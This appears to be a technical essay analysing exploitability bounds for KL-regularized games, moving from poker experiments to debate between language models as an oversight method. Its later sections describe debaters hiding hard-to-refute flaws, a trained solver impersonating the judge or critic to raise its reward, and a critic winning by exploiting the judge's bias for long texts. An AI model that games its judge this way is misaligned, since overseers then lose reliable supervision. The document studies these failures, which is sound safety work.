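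The per-move bound shows how much error can remain in such a game even with unlimited data. With 20 steps, rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, 10 actions per player, uniform references and τ = 0.1, the bound on the original gap is 9.2, compared with total payoffs that range from 0 to 20.

Both papers also replace the exact equilibrium calculation with self-play, which adds an error of order 1/√T after T iterations. Ignoring constants, reducing this error to 1/n takes n² iterations, or 100 million for 10,000 records. The predictive update would need only about 300 iterations to reach the same regularized gap of 0.0001 in a matrix game with 100 actions per player, payoffs between −1 and 1, and τ = 0.1. But it requires the expected payoff of every action at each step, which is practical only for short lists of actions.

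### Lowering the temperature or moving the reference

Training can remove the penalty's error by lowering τ in stages, starting each stage from the previous stage's policies. A stage takes roughly 1/τ iterations, so repeatedly halving τ takes about twice as many iterations in total as the last stage alone. Alternatively, training can keep τ fixed and periodically make the current policy the new reference. If an action has a fixed advantage, each round multiplies its odds by the same factor, so K rounds at temperature τ produce the same policy as one round at τ/K. In the earlier example of a better action with reference probability 10^−20, five rounds at τ = 0.1 raise its probability to 98%, just as one round at τ = 0.02 does. Each round keeps the strong penalty and is still easy to solve. However, the limit on how far the players can move from the original reference no longer holds, so this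 method is unsuitable if the penalty was meant to keep play close to human or trusted behaviour.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, prove that resetting the reference works when each round reaches its regularized equilibrium. With the entropy-based penalty, their lemma states that

KL(z*‖old) ≥ KL(z*‖new) + KL(new‖old),

where z* is any Nash pair, "old" is the reference pair, "new" is the regularized equilibrium, and each divergence is summed over the players. Every round therefore brings the players closer to every Nash equilibrium at once, unless they are already at one.

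The duality gap need not fall every time, though. Solving the coin game numerically at τ = 1, with fair coins as the first reference, gives:

| Round | Player 1: Heads | Player 2: Heads | Divergence of Nash pair (nats) | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.113 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.478 | 0.638 | 0.074 | 0.246 |
| 2 | 0.525 | 0.729 | 0.051 | 0.204 |
| 3 | 0.599 | 0.767 | 0.036 | 0.168 |
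| 4 | 0.668 | 0.766 | 0.026 | 0.103 |
| 5 | 0.715 | 0.739 | 0.019 | 0.169 |

The policies spiral in towards the equilibrium. Player 1 is almost exactly at the Nash probability of 2/3 in round 4 but moves past it in round 5, and the gap rises from 0.103 to 0.169. After 40 rounds the gap is below 0.001, so a single large reading during such a run is not evidence that training has failed.

The convergence theorem assumes a Nash equilibrium that gives every complete plan of play a positive probability. Kuhn poker has no such equilibrium. If both players used every plan some of the time, a player with the best card would sometimes face a bet, and plans that fold there would lose money. The lemma still applies, but the proof that the policies converge to a Nash equilibrium does not cover this game.

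The theorem also gives no convergence rate. Among the five reset-based methods that Yu and colleagues compare, only Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent has one. This method adds the pull towards the reference directly to the payoff gradient. Its error after T iterations is of order log T/√T, and it has to evaluate every decision point in the game at each update.

### Measured exploitability in poker

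NashPG is a practical version of this procedure that learns from sampled games. It adds a per-decision KL penalty to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and resets the reference after a fixed number of updates. Yu and colleagues state that it has no formal convergence guarantee, because it stops each round early and measures divergence at individual decisions instead of over complete plans.

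Yu and colleagues tested three methods at a range of penalty strengths on Kuhn poker and on Leduc poker, which has six cards and two betting rounds. Both games are small enough to compute exact best responses. NashPG and Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD) reset their references, while magnetic mirror descent kept a uniform one. Each method ran for 50,000 updates in Kuhn poker and 250,000 in Leduc poker, and the methods that reset divided these into 20 and 25 rounds, respectively. Yu and colleagues define exploitability as the average of the two players' gains, so the duality gap is twice their figure.

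For all three methods, the final exploitability was roughly U-shaped in the penalty strength. When the penalty was too weak, it no longer stabilized training, and noise from sampling the games made the policies worse. When it was too strong, magnetic mirror descent settled at an equilibrium further from Nash play, while NashPG and R-NaD remained stable but moved so little in each round that they ran out of updates before reaching low exploitability. With a penalty this strong, more training would help NashPG and R-NaD but not magnetic mirror descent.

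A strength of 0.2 worked well for all three methods in both games, and NashPG showed no sign of diverging at that strength or above. This setting is a poor guide to other games, since even these two use different payoff scales. A player can win or lose up to 2 chips in Kuhn poker and 13 in Leduc poker, but Yu and colleagues divide the Leduc payoffs by 20 for training. Relative to the payoff range, regularization at 0.2 is about three times as strong in Leduc poker as in Kuhn poker.

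The theoretical guarantee at τ = 0.2 is weak. In Kuhn poker, one player makes at most two decisions and the other makes one, with two options each time. With uniform references, the per-move bound is therefore 0.2 × 3 × log 2, or 0.42. In the averaged measure this is 0.21, almost four times the value of the game. The bound alone would allow very poor play, so evidence that play is good at this strength must come from measuring exploitability.

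Lowering the strength during training failed in Yu and colleagues' Kuhn poker experiments, which reduced it linearly from 0.2 or 0.4 to 0.001. Exploitability fell steadily at first, but rose as the penalty became small and eventually diverged. Also reducing the learning rate to zero slowed training without preventing the divergence. Yu and colleagues point to the convergence condition for magnetic mirror descent, which requires the step size to be small relative to the penalty strength. But when both fall linearly and the learning rate reaches zero, the ratio of strength to learning rate never drops below its initial value. If the condition holds at the start, it therefore holds throughout, so violating it cannot fully explain the failure. The condition assumes exact gradients, and sampling noise is a more likely cause. These runs are evidence against one kind of schedule in a noisy setting,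 but do not contradict the guarantees for exact updates.

NashPG, which resets the reference, usually ended with lower exploitability than magnetic mirror descent. This is what one would expect if the resets remove the error from a fixed reference, and Leal's runs with exact best responses are consistent with this. The shared PPO settings in *NashPG* include an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.1. If this bonus stayed active in NashPG, it would act as a second penalty with a fixed uniform reference, and the resets would not remove the error it causes.

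The training algorithm also had a large effect. When Yu and colleagues replaced R-NaD's update rule with PPO but kept its resets, exploitability sometimes rose in Kuhn and Leduc poker but fell substantially in larger games. In the larger games, much of the difference between R-NaD and NashPG therefore came from how well each method solved its rounds.

Yu and colleagues could still measure exploitability exactly in small hidden-information versions of Hex and tic-tac-toe, which have more than 20 million information sets each. For Liar's Dice, Battleship and no-limit Texas Hold'em, they instead trained a PPO opponent against each finished policy for 10,000 updates. They also played the methods against each other. NashPG won an average of 0.105 stacks per game against magnetic mirror descent in Texas Hold'em, with a standard deviation of 0.021 across runs. In Liar's Dice its average was 0.010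 with a standard deviation of 0.040, too small a lead to show that either method is better. Neither test gives an upper bound on exploitability. For games of this size, the theorems can give one only from τ, the reference policy and a regularized gap that nobody has measured.

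## What the bounds say about a debate between language models

A debate between language models is a much larger game than poker, because each action is a whole text. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed such debates in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way to supervise AI systems on questions that people can't check unaided. Two models argue over an answer, a judge who may know less than they do picks the winner, and training rewards each model for winning. The three researchers hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than a true one against a capable opponent.

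*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) recounts the main theoretical result from that work. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial-time computation can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that probably includes problems far too hard for the judge alone. Trained debaters do not play perfectly, so we need to know how much imperfect play matters.

### Solutions, critiques and votes

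In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters at Google DeepMind on competition-style maths problems. Player 1, Alice, writes a solution. Player 2, Bob, reads it and writes a critique. A weaker model, fixed throughout training, then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's payoff r is her share of the votes, and Bob's is 1 − r. Subtracting 1/2 from both payoffs makes the game zero-sum and leaves every best-response gain unchanged. The payoff range is 1, so a bound of 1 or more on the duality gap is vacuous.

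One model plays both roles, with a different prompt for each, and reasons privately before writing the text that the judge and the other player see. Bob's policy specifies a probability distribution over critiques for each solution that Alice might write, so the game is sequential and has two moves. Kenton and colleagues also tested a version with a third move, in which Alice replies to the critique.

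In a related game, two models answer the same prompt separately, and the payoff is the probability that a person prefers the first answer to the second. Munos and colleagues used this game with a KL penalty in their 2024 work on Nash learning from human feedback, which Zhang and colleagues cite as a motivation for their analysis. Both players have the same reference policy and the same options, so they have the same policy x at the regularized equilibrium. That policy wins half the time against itself, so its exploitability is maxᵢ u(i,x) − 1/2, which is at most 1/2.

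Zhang and colleagues use payoffs from −1 to 1. Converting a win rate P to this scale as 2P − 1 doubles every payoff difference, so a penalty weight of 0.02 on their scale has the same effect as τ = 0.01 on win rates.

### Text lengths and penalties in current training

The texts in these games vary widely in length. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words but did not limit the length of solutions. When they tried training without a limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. They also mention a concurrent experiment that limited its debaters' reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words). In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), each debater argues for an assigned statement over three rounds, with a word limit, and is not allowed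 to concede. At 100 words a round, each debater would write roughly 400 tokens.

Much less is public about the penalties. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes debate and self-play training as using either policy-gradient updates or KL-constrained objectives, so a penalty is common but not universal. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) includes a KL penalty in a zero-sum game between a model that writes tasks and a model that solves them. The penalty keeps the models close to the reference and stops the task-writer from producing meaningless strings that defeat the solver. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses a variant of Direct Preference Optimization, whose loss is derived from a KL-regularized objective.

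Guan and Hou trained one of their two debaters with a KL penalty towards the base model, but do not state the penalty's weight. Kenton and colleagues describe their training algorithm only as proprietary, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes a KL penalty. In a run without one, τ is zero, so any exploitability comes from training that has not reached equilibrium.

A published penalty coefficient would still need converting to τ. Guan and Hou used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which in its standard form samples several replies to each prompt and measures each reward in standard deviations from the group's mean. The coefficient is therefore relative to a standard deviation rather than a full win. If the judge's votes for a group of replies have a standard deviation of 0.25, a coefficient of 0.01 acts like τ = 0.0025. The effective temperature varies by prompt and is lowest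 where all replies earn about the same reward.

Averaging over tokens also causes confusion. Standard GRPO averages both the KL term and the reward term over a reply's tokens. For replies of equal length the two divisions cancel, so the coefficient weights the total divergence of the text. If a program instead subtracts the average KL per token from an undivided reward, the division does not cancel, and a coefficient of 0.01 on a 1,000-token text corresponds to τ = 0.00001. The sampling temperature used to generate text is a different quantity from τ.

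### From counting texts to pooling arguments

Suppose each debater writes 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 10^5000 such texts, and the natural logarithm of 10^5000 is about 11,500. If the reference policy were uniform over all of them, the bound on the duality gap would be about 23,000τ. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 would require τ to be near 4 × 10^−6, and the bound is vacuous for any τ above about 4 × 10^−5. The sharp constant, which helped in small games, lowers the bound by less than 0.1% here. Shorter texts reduce the bound only in proportion to their length, so if Bob writes a 150-word critique, or roughly 200 tokens, his share of the bound is still about 2,300τ.

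Real references are language models rather than uniform distributions, which would write gibberish. But the bound for a single best text is still poor, even for a text the model could easily write. If the model gives each successive token a probability of 0.6, a 1,000-token text has a reference probability of about e^−511. At τ = 0.01, the bound on that player's gain is then 5.1.

The bound is this weak because it counts every rewording as a different action. The version for sets of near-best actions uses their combined reference mass instead. If all the replies that do about as well as the best one have a total reference mass of e^−50, each player loses at most 50τ to the penalty, or 0.5 at τ = 0.01. This is exactly the maximum exploitability of a policy in a preference game, so the bound is vacuous there. In a debate, the two players' bounds add up to 1, which is also a vacuous bound on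 the duality gap.

If each text has a probability of e^−511, it takes e^461 of them to reach a total probability of e^−50. The number of rewordings grows exponentially with length, so about 1.6 equally likely and equally good options at each token would be enough. Together, those options would have a probability of about 95% at each token, so a thousand tokens give 0.95^1000, or about e^−50. The assumption is therefore roughly that the reference model, having written a strong argument up to some point, chooses an acceptable next token about 95% of the time.

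Pooling also applies when the penalty covers private reasoning as well as the visible reply. The judge sees only the reply, so all lines of reasoning that lead to the same reply earn the same payoff and belong to the same set. The relevant mass is therefore the total probability that the reference model ends up writing a good reply. Counting tokens instead would add 115,000 nats for 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Reasoning can in fact greatly increase the probability of a good reply when it helps the model find the right argument before it starts to write.

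In a sequential debate, these figures must hold at the positions that the bound considers. For Bob, this means the reference model must have a reasonable chance of writing a good critique of the solutions that Alice's trained policy produces, as well as of typical solutions. Training may have made Alice's solutions very different from those the reference model writes.

### Arguments too rare to use

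A bound of 0.5 may reflect loose analysis or a real weakness. Suppose Alice's solution has a flaw, and the judge always votes for her unless Bob explains it, in which case the judge always votes for Bob. At τ = 0.01, the payoff Bob gains by explaining the flaw multiplies the odds that he does so by e^100. If all adequate explanations have a total reference mass of e^−50, Bob gives one practically every time, and his true gain from deviating is close to zero. If the mass is e^−150, he practically never gives one, and the weakness is real because he could raise his payoff from 0 to 1 by deviating.

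An explanation can have a mass of e^−150 without being bizarre. Over a 200-token critique, that mass corresponds to an average probability of about 47% for the acceptable options at each token. In practice, the improbability is more likely to be concentrated in a few tokens where the critique first identifies the flaw, with the remaining tokens fairly probable given those.

Partial advantages are easier to miss. A critique with a mass of e^−50 that switches 46% of the judge's votes to Bob would appear only about 2% of the time at τ = 0.01. Bob would lose 0.45 on average by using it so rarely, which is close to the limit of 0.5.

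Bob's KL penalty can also affect Alice's choice of solution, because the zero-sum form of the regularized game adds it to her payoff. Suppose she can choose an honest solution that wins 45% of the votes whatever Bob writes, or a flawed one that wins them all unless Bob explains the flaw. If the reference model gives the explanation probability e^−50 and τ = 0.01, Bob explains the flaw nearly every time but incurs a penalty of 0.5. The flawed solution is therefore worth 0.5 to Alice in the regularized game, compared with 0.45 for the honest one. If the reference model is equally likely to write either solution, she chooses the flawed one more than 99% of the time and receives almost no votes.

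This resembles obfuscated arguments, which Guan and Hou describe as a known failure of earlier debate designs. In that failure, a dishonest debater hides a flaw in a part of the argument that is easy to write but very hard to refute. Here, the opponent can write the refutation but incurs a large KL penalty for doing so. In training methods such as GRPO, each role's KL term usually appears only in that role's objective, so Alice has no incentive to raise Bob's penalty. But she can still benefit from flaws whose explanations are too improbable for Bob to use.

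Pooling helps much less with tricks that depend on exact wording, such as the strings that the penalty suppresses in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, than with arguments that still work when reworded. Suppressing these strings in training is useful if nobody else will use them. But a debater that never sees such a string gets no training in defending against it, and an opponent without the penalty can use it.

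### Opponents who stay near the reference

An opponent limited to policies within K nats of the reference can gain at most Kτ, however many texts there are. The research group Arcadia Alignment (2026) studied opponents of roughly this kind. They sampled many texts from a model, without changing its weights, to approximate a debater who writes N drafts and submits the one with the best expected result. Such a debater submits any given text at most N times as often as the original model writes it, so its divergence from the model is at most log N, or 3.0 nats for 20 drafts.

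At the exact regularized equilibrium with τ = 0.01, Bob could gain at most 0.03 by choosing the best of 20 critiques from the reference model. The bound is much weaker for an opponent that continues training on the game, because training can move a model hundreds of nats from where it began.

In Arcadia Alignment's tests, using up to 20 drafts changed the win rate of the debater who proposes solutions by more than 20 percentage points. A gain of 0.2 with at most 3.0 nats means that the original model and its opponent were not a regularized equilibrium at any τ below about 0.067 and had a duality gap of at least 0.2 in those settings.

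The theorem of Kubicek and colleagues for references close to equilibrium helps little when the reference pair has a large gap. Suppose both debaters write at once, so that the one-shot version applies, and the references' gap is exactly 0.2. Even with the improved constant, the bound is 0.2 + √(0.1/τ), which is vacuous below τ ≈ 0.16. The reference-mass bound, with e^−50 for each player, is vacuous from τ = 0.01 upwards. Neither bound is therefore informative for temperatures between 0.01 and about 0.16.

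The next table collects these calculations for 1,000-token texts and payoffs between 0 and 1. The fourth column gives the reference mass at which a debater uses an argument that turns a certain loss into a certain win half the time it debates. The last column applies to a debater that chooses the best of 20 drafts from the reference model.

| τ | Bound on the gap from token counts | Bound per player with mass e^−50 | Mass of a decisive argument used half the time | Limit on the gain from 20 drafts |
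|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,300 | 5 | e^−10 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 230 | 0.5 | e^−100 | 0.03 |
| 0.001 | 23 | 0.05 | e^−1000 | 0.003 |
| 0.0001 | 2.3 | 0.005 | e^−10000 | 0.0003 |

### What samples can show about exploitability

The mass of e^−50 in these calculations is an assumption, and sampling cannot confirm it. A million samples from the reference model will usually include a type of reply only if its mass is above about one in a million, or e^−14. Finding a type with mass e^−50 would take around 5 × 10^21 samples. If none of the million samples wins, the winning replies probably have a mass below 3 × 10^−6. But this is an upper limit on their mass, and the bound on exploitability requires a lower limit.

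Finding good replies does not show how good the best reply is, either. Suppose one sampled critique in a thousand wins 70% of the votes. The mass of critiques at that level is then about 0.001, but a critique that was never sampled might win 95%. The bound would have to allow for the 25-point difference, and the samples cannot show whether such a critique exists.

The exact formula for the gain has the same problem. At a regularized equilibrium, Bob's gain against a given solution is τ times the difference between the largest value of log(y(j)/σ(j)) and its average under his policy y, where σ is his reference policy. Both models assign a probability to any text, so this log-ratio is easy to compute for each sampled critique, and its average is easy to estimate. But the maximum is over all possible critiques, including ones that the trained model never writes.

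The largest log-ratio in a sample therefore gives a lower bound on the gain. If the average is 40 nats, the largest sampled value is 62 and τ = 0.01, Bob could gain at least 0.22, provided the policies are at equilibrium. Samples can also help test for equilibrium, where Bob's payoff from a critique minus τ times its log-ratio is the same for every critique of the same solution. If this quantity varies by more than the noise in the judge's votes, training has not reached equilibrium. Even if it is constant across the sampled critiques, it could differ for an unsampled one.

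Training an attacker against a fixed debater also gives only a lower bound, for the same reason as in card games and board games. Kenton and colleagues played checkpoints of their model against slightly earlier and later ones. Alice kept improving until about 40% of the way through training and Bob until about 25%. After that, they found no consistent improvement and no clear cycling. This is evidence that the run had settled, but all the opponents came from that run and could share its weaknesses. Their trial without a word limit shows how much the choice of opponents can matter. A critic allowed to write long texts won on almost every problem, and no test with critics limited to 150 words would have revealed that weakness.

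Arcadia Alignment avoided a learned attacker by building a finite game for each question, in which a program can compute exact best responses. Each game had 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and building it took about 52,500 calls to the debating model and $500. However, 50 samples are likely to miss any given type of critique whose probability is well below one in 50, so a policy could have zero exploitability in the sampled game and still lose to a text that wasn't sampled.

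Arcadia Alignment found no significant improvement in the accuracy of the chosen solutions when they optimized the critic as well as the proposer. They treat this as inconclusive, partly because noise grows as optimization concentrates on fewer samples. Their critics also chose from at most ten drafts, which kept them within 2.3 nats of the reference, so the result doesn't show what a critic much further from the reference might do.

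### The accuracy that debate proposals need

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed prover–estimator debate to deal with obfuscated arguments. A prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks the subclaim where the estimator seems most mistaken, and the process repeats until it reaches a claim simple enough for a trusted check. According to Guan and Hou's summary of the guarantee, a prover who makes correct claims and breaks them down properly has a positive expected reward, while one who does not has a negative expected reward, provided the estimator's probabilities are well calibrated.

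The guarantee depends on three conditions. Small changes in the subclaims' probabilities must not drastically change the truth of the main claim. The claim must have a proof that splits into checkable pieces within a reasonable number of steps. The estimator must play a best response to the prover, though Guan and Hou relax this to an approximate best response when they discuss real models. Buhl and colleagues (2025) rely on such requirements in their sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. According to Guan and Hou, Buhl and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a pre-trained language model through a debate process that satisfies the theory.

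A guarantee about the sign of a reward gives no tolerance until someone specifies how far from zero the reward is. If dishonest solutions earn at least δ less than the game's value against equilibrium play by the critic, the earlier ε/δ argument limits their probability to the duality gap divided by δ. With near-best replies of mass e^−50 for both players, this requires:

| Loss from a dishonest solution | Highest acceptable rate of dishonesty | Largest duality gap | τ with mass e^−50 | τ from token counts |
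|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.025 | 2.5 × 10^−4 | 1.1 × 10^−6 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.005 | 5 × 10^−5 | 2.2 × 10^−7 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.001 | 1 × 10^−5 | 4.3 × 10^−8 |

The guarantee requires these temperatures, but a debater could be honest at higher ones. The table also assumes that the replies making up the mass of e^−50 are all equally good. If they are only within 0.01 of the best, the allowance for two players is 0.02, which by itself exceeds the largest acceptable gap in the last two rows.

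Checking the payoffs this precisely takes many debates. The average of 10,000 independent debates has a standard error of up to 0.005, so distinguishing a gap of 0.005 from zero would take several times as many, even if the best opponents were already available.

An average over questions can also hide the worst cases. A mean gap of 0.005 could come from a gap of 0.5 on one question in a hundred, and a debater could be dishonest every time on those questions. A low overall rate of dishonesty is little reassurance if those are the questions where dishonesty does the most harm, such as questions about another model's safety. A guarantee for them would need a separate bound on that type of question.

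The bounds fit prover–estimator debate less directly than they fit Alice and Bob's game. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to minimize the squared error of its probabilities and the prover to maximize a separate reward. Because these two objectives do not add up to a constant, the reference-mass bound no longer limits how far the prover's result falls short of a game value. It still limits how much the prover could gain against a fixed estimator.

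### Judge error and unfinished training

All these calculations take the judge's votes as the payoff. A pair of debaters could be at an exact Nash equilibrium and still mislead the judge, because the equilibrium belongs to the game that the judge actually scores. Suppose a perfect judge would give each pair of texts an expected score within e of the real judge's. Each player's best-response value then changes by at most e, so

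gap with a perfect judge ≤ gap with the real judge + 2e.

With e = 0.2, the gap in the game the designers intended could be as large as 0.4 even if the gap in the scored game is zero. The error e is also a worst case over all texts, including ones written to fool the judge, so a judge that is right 90% of the time on ordinary debates could have an e close to 1.

Lowering τ brings the debaters closer to equilibrium in the scored game, which can make the judge's errors more damaging. When Kenton and colleagues trained Alice without a critic, strong optimization kept raising her reward while the accuracy of her answers fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or Bob. With a critic, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one.

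The judge can also fail to reward a true argument. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with the correct answers. He learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the correct verdict. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier findings on the benefits of debate as uneven, and in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the human judges benefited.

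The third source of error is training that never reaches the equilibrium. The softmax formula weights every text according to its payoff, even if no one has sampled it, but reinforcement learning can reward only the texts that a model writes. For example, Bob's explanation of the flaw has a reference mass of e^−50. At τ = 0.01, he gives it almost every time in the regularized equilibrium, but a model that samples from the reference would almost never write it, and so would almost never be rewarded for it.

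If Bob stays at the reference, he could gain 1 by deviating in the original game and 0.5 in the regularized one. The bound for approximate equilibria adds this regularized gap of 0.5 to the penalty term 50τ, which is also 0.5 at τ = 0.01, and gives exactly 1. Lowering τ to 0.001 shrinks the penalty term to 0.05 but raises the regularized gap to 0.95, so the total remains 1. A model can still learn a rare argument in stages when partial versions of it also win votes. It may also learn to look for a certain kind of flaw on easier problems and carry that habit over to harder ones.

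Debaters can also share weights, which the theory treats as separate. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains a single model to play both sides of turn-based zero-sum games, and warns that optimizing the same weights for opposing objectives can make training unstable. Kenton and colleagues note that Alice and Bob may interfere with each other's learning, and they cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable.

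Guan and Hou's debaters seem to have ended training well short of the equilibrium the theory describes. Guan and Hou mostly analyze a one-billion-parameter model, trained for up to 100 iterations on questions about long passages. The prover's KL divergence from the base model barely changed, its average reward remained negative or near zero, and the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. Models with three and eight billion parameters showed similar problems. In a sample transcript, the subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 0.5.

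They attribute this to a structural mismatch between the incentives of the game and what gradient-based training can learn. Their evidence does not rule out simpler explanations, several of which they list as limitations, including small models, shallow debates and noisy rewards. A flat KL curve could also mean that the penalty was strong enough to make the base model nearly a best reply. Best-of-N sampling could help distinguish these explanations. If the penalty alone kept the prover close to the base model, choosing the best of 20 drafts from the base model would raise its expected reward by no more than about 3.0τ, with τ in the units of that reward. A larger improvement would mean that training had failed to learn better replies that the base model could already produce.
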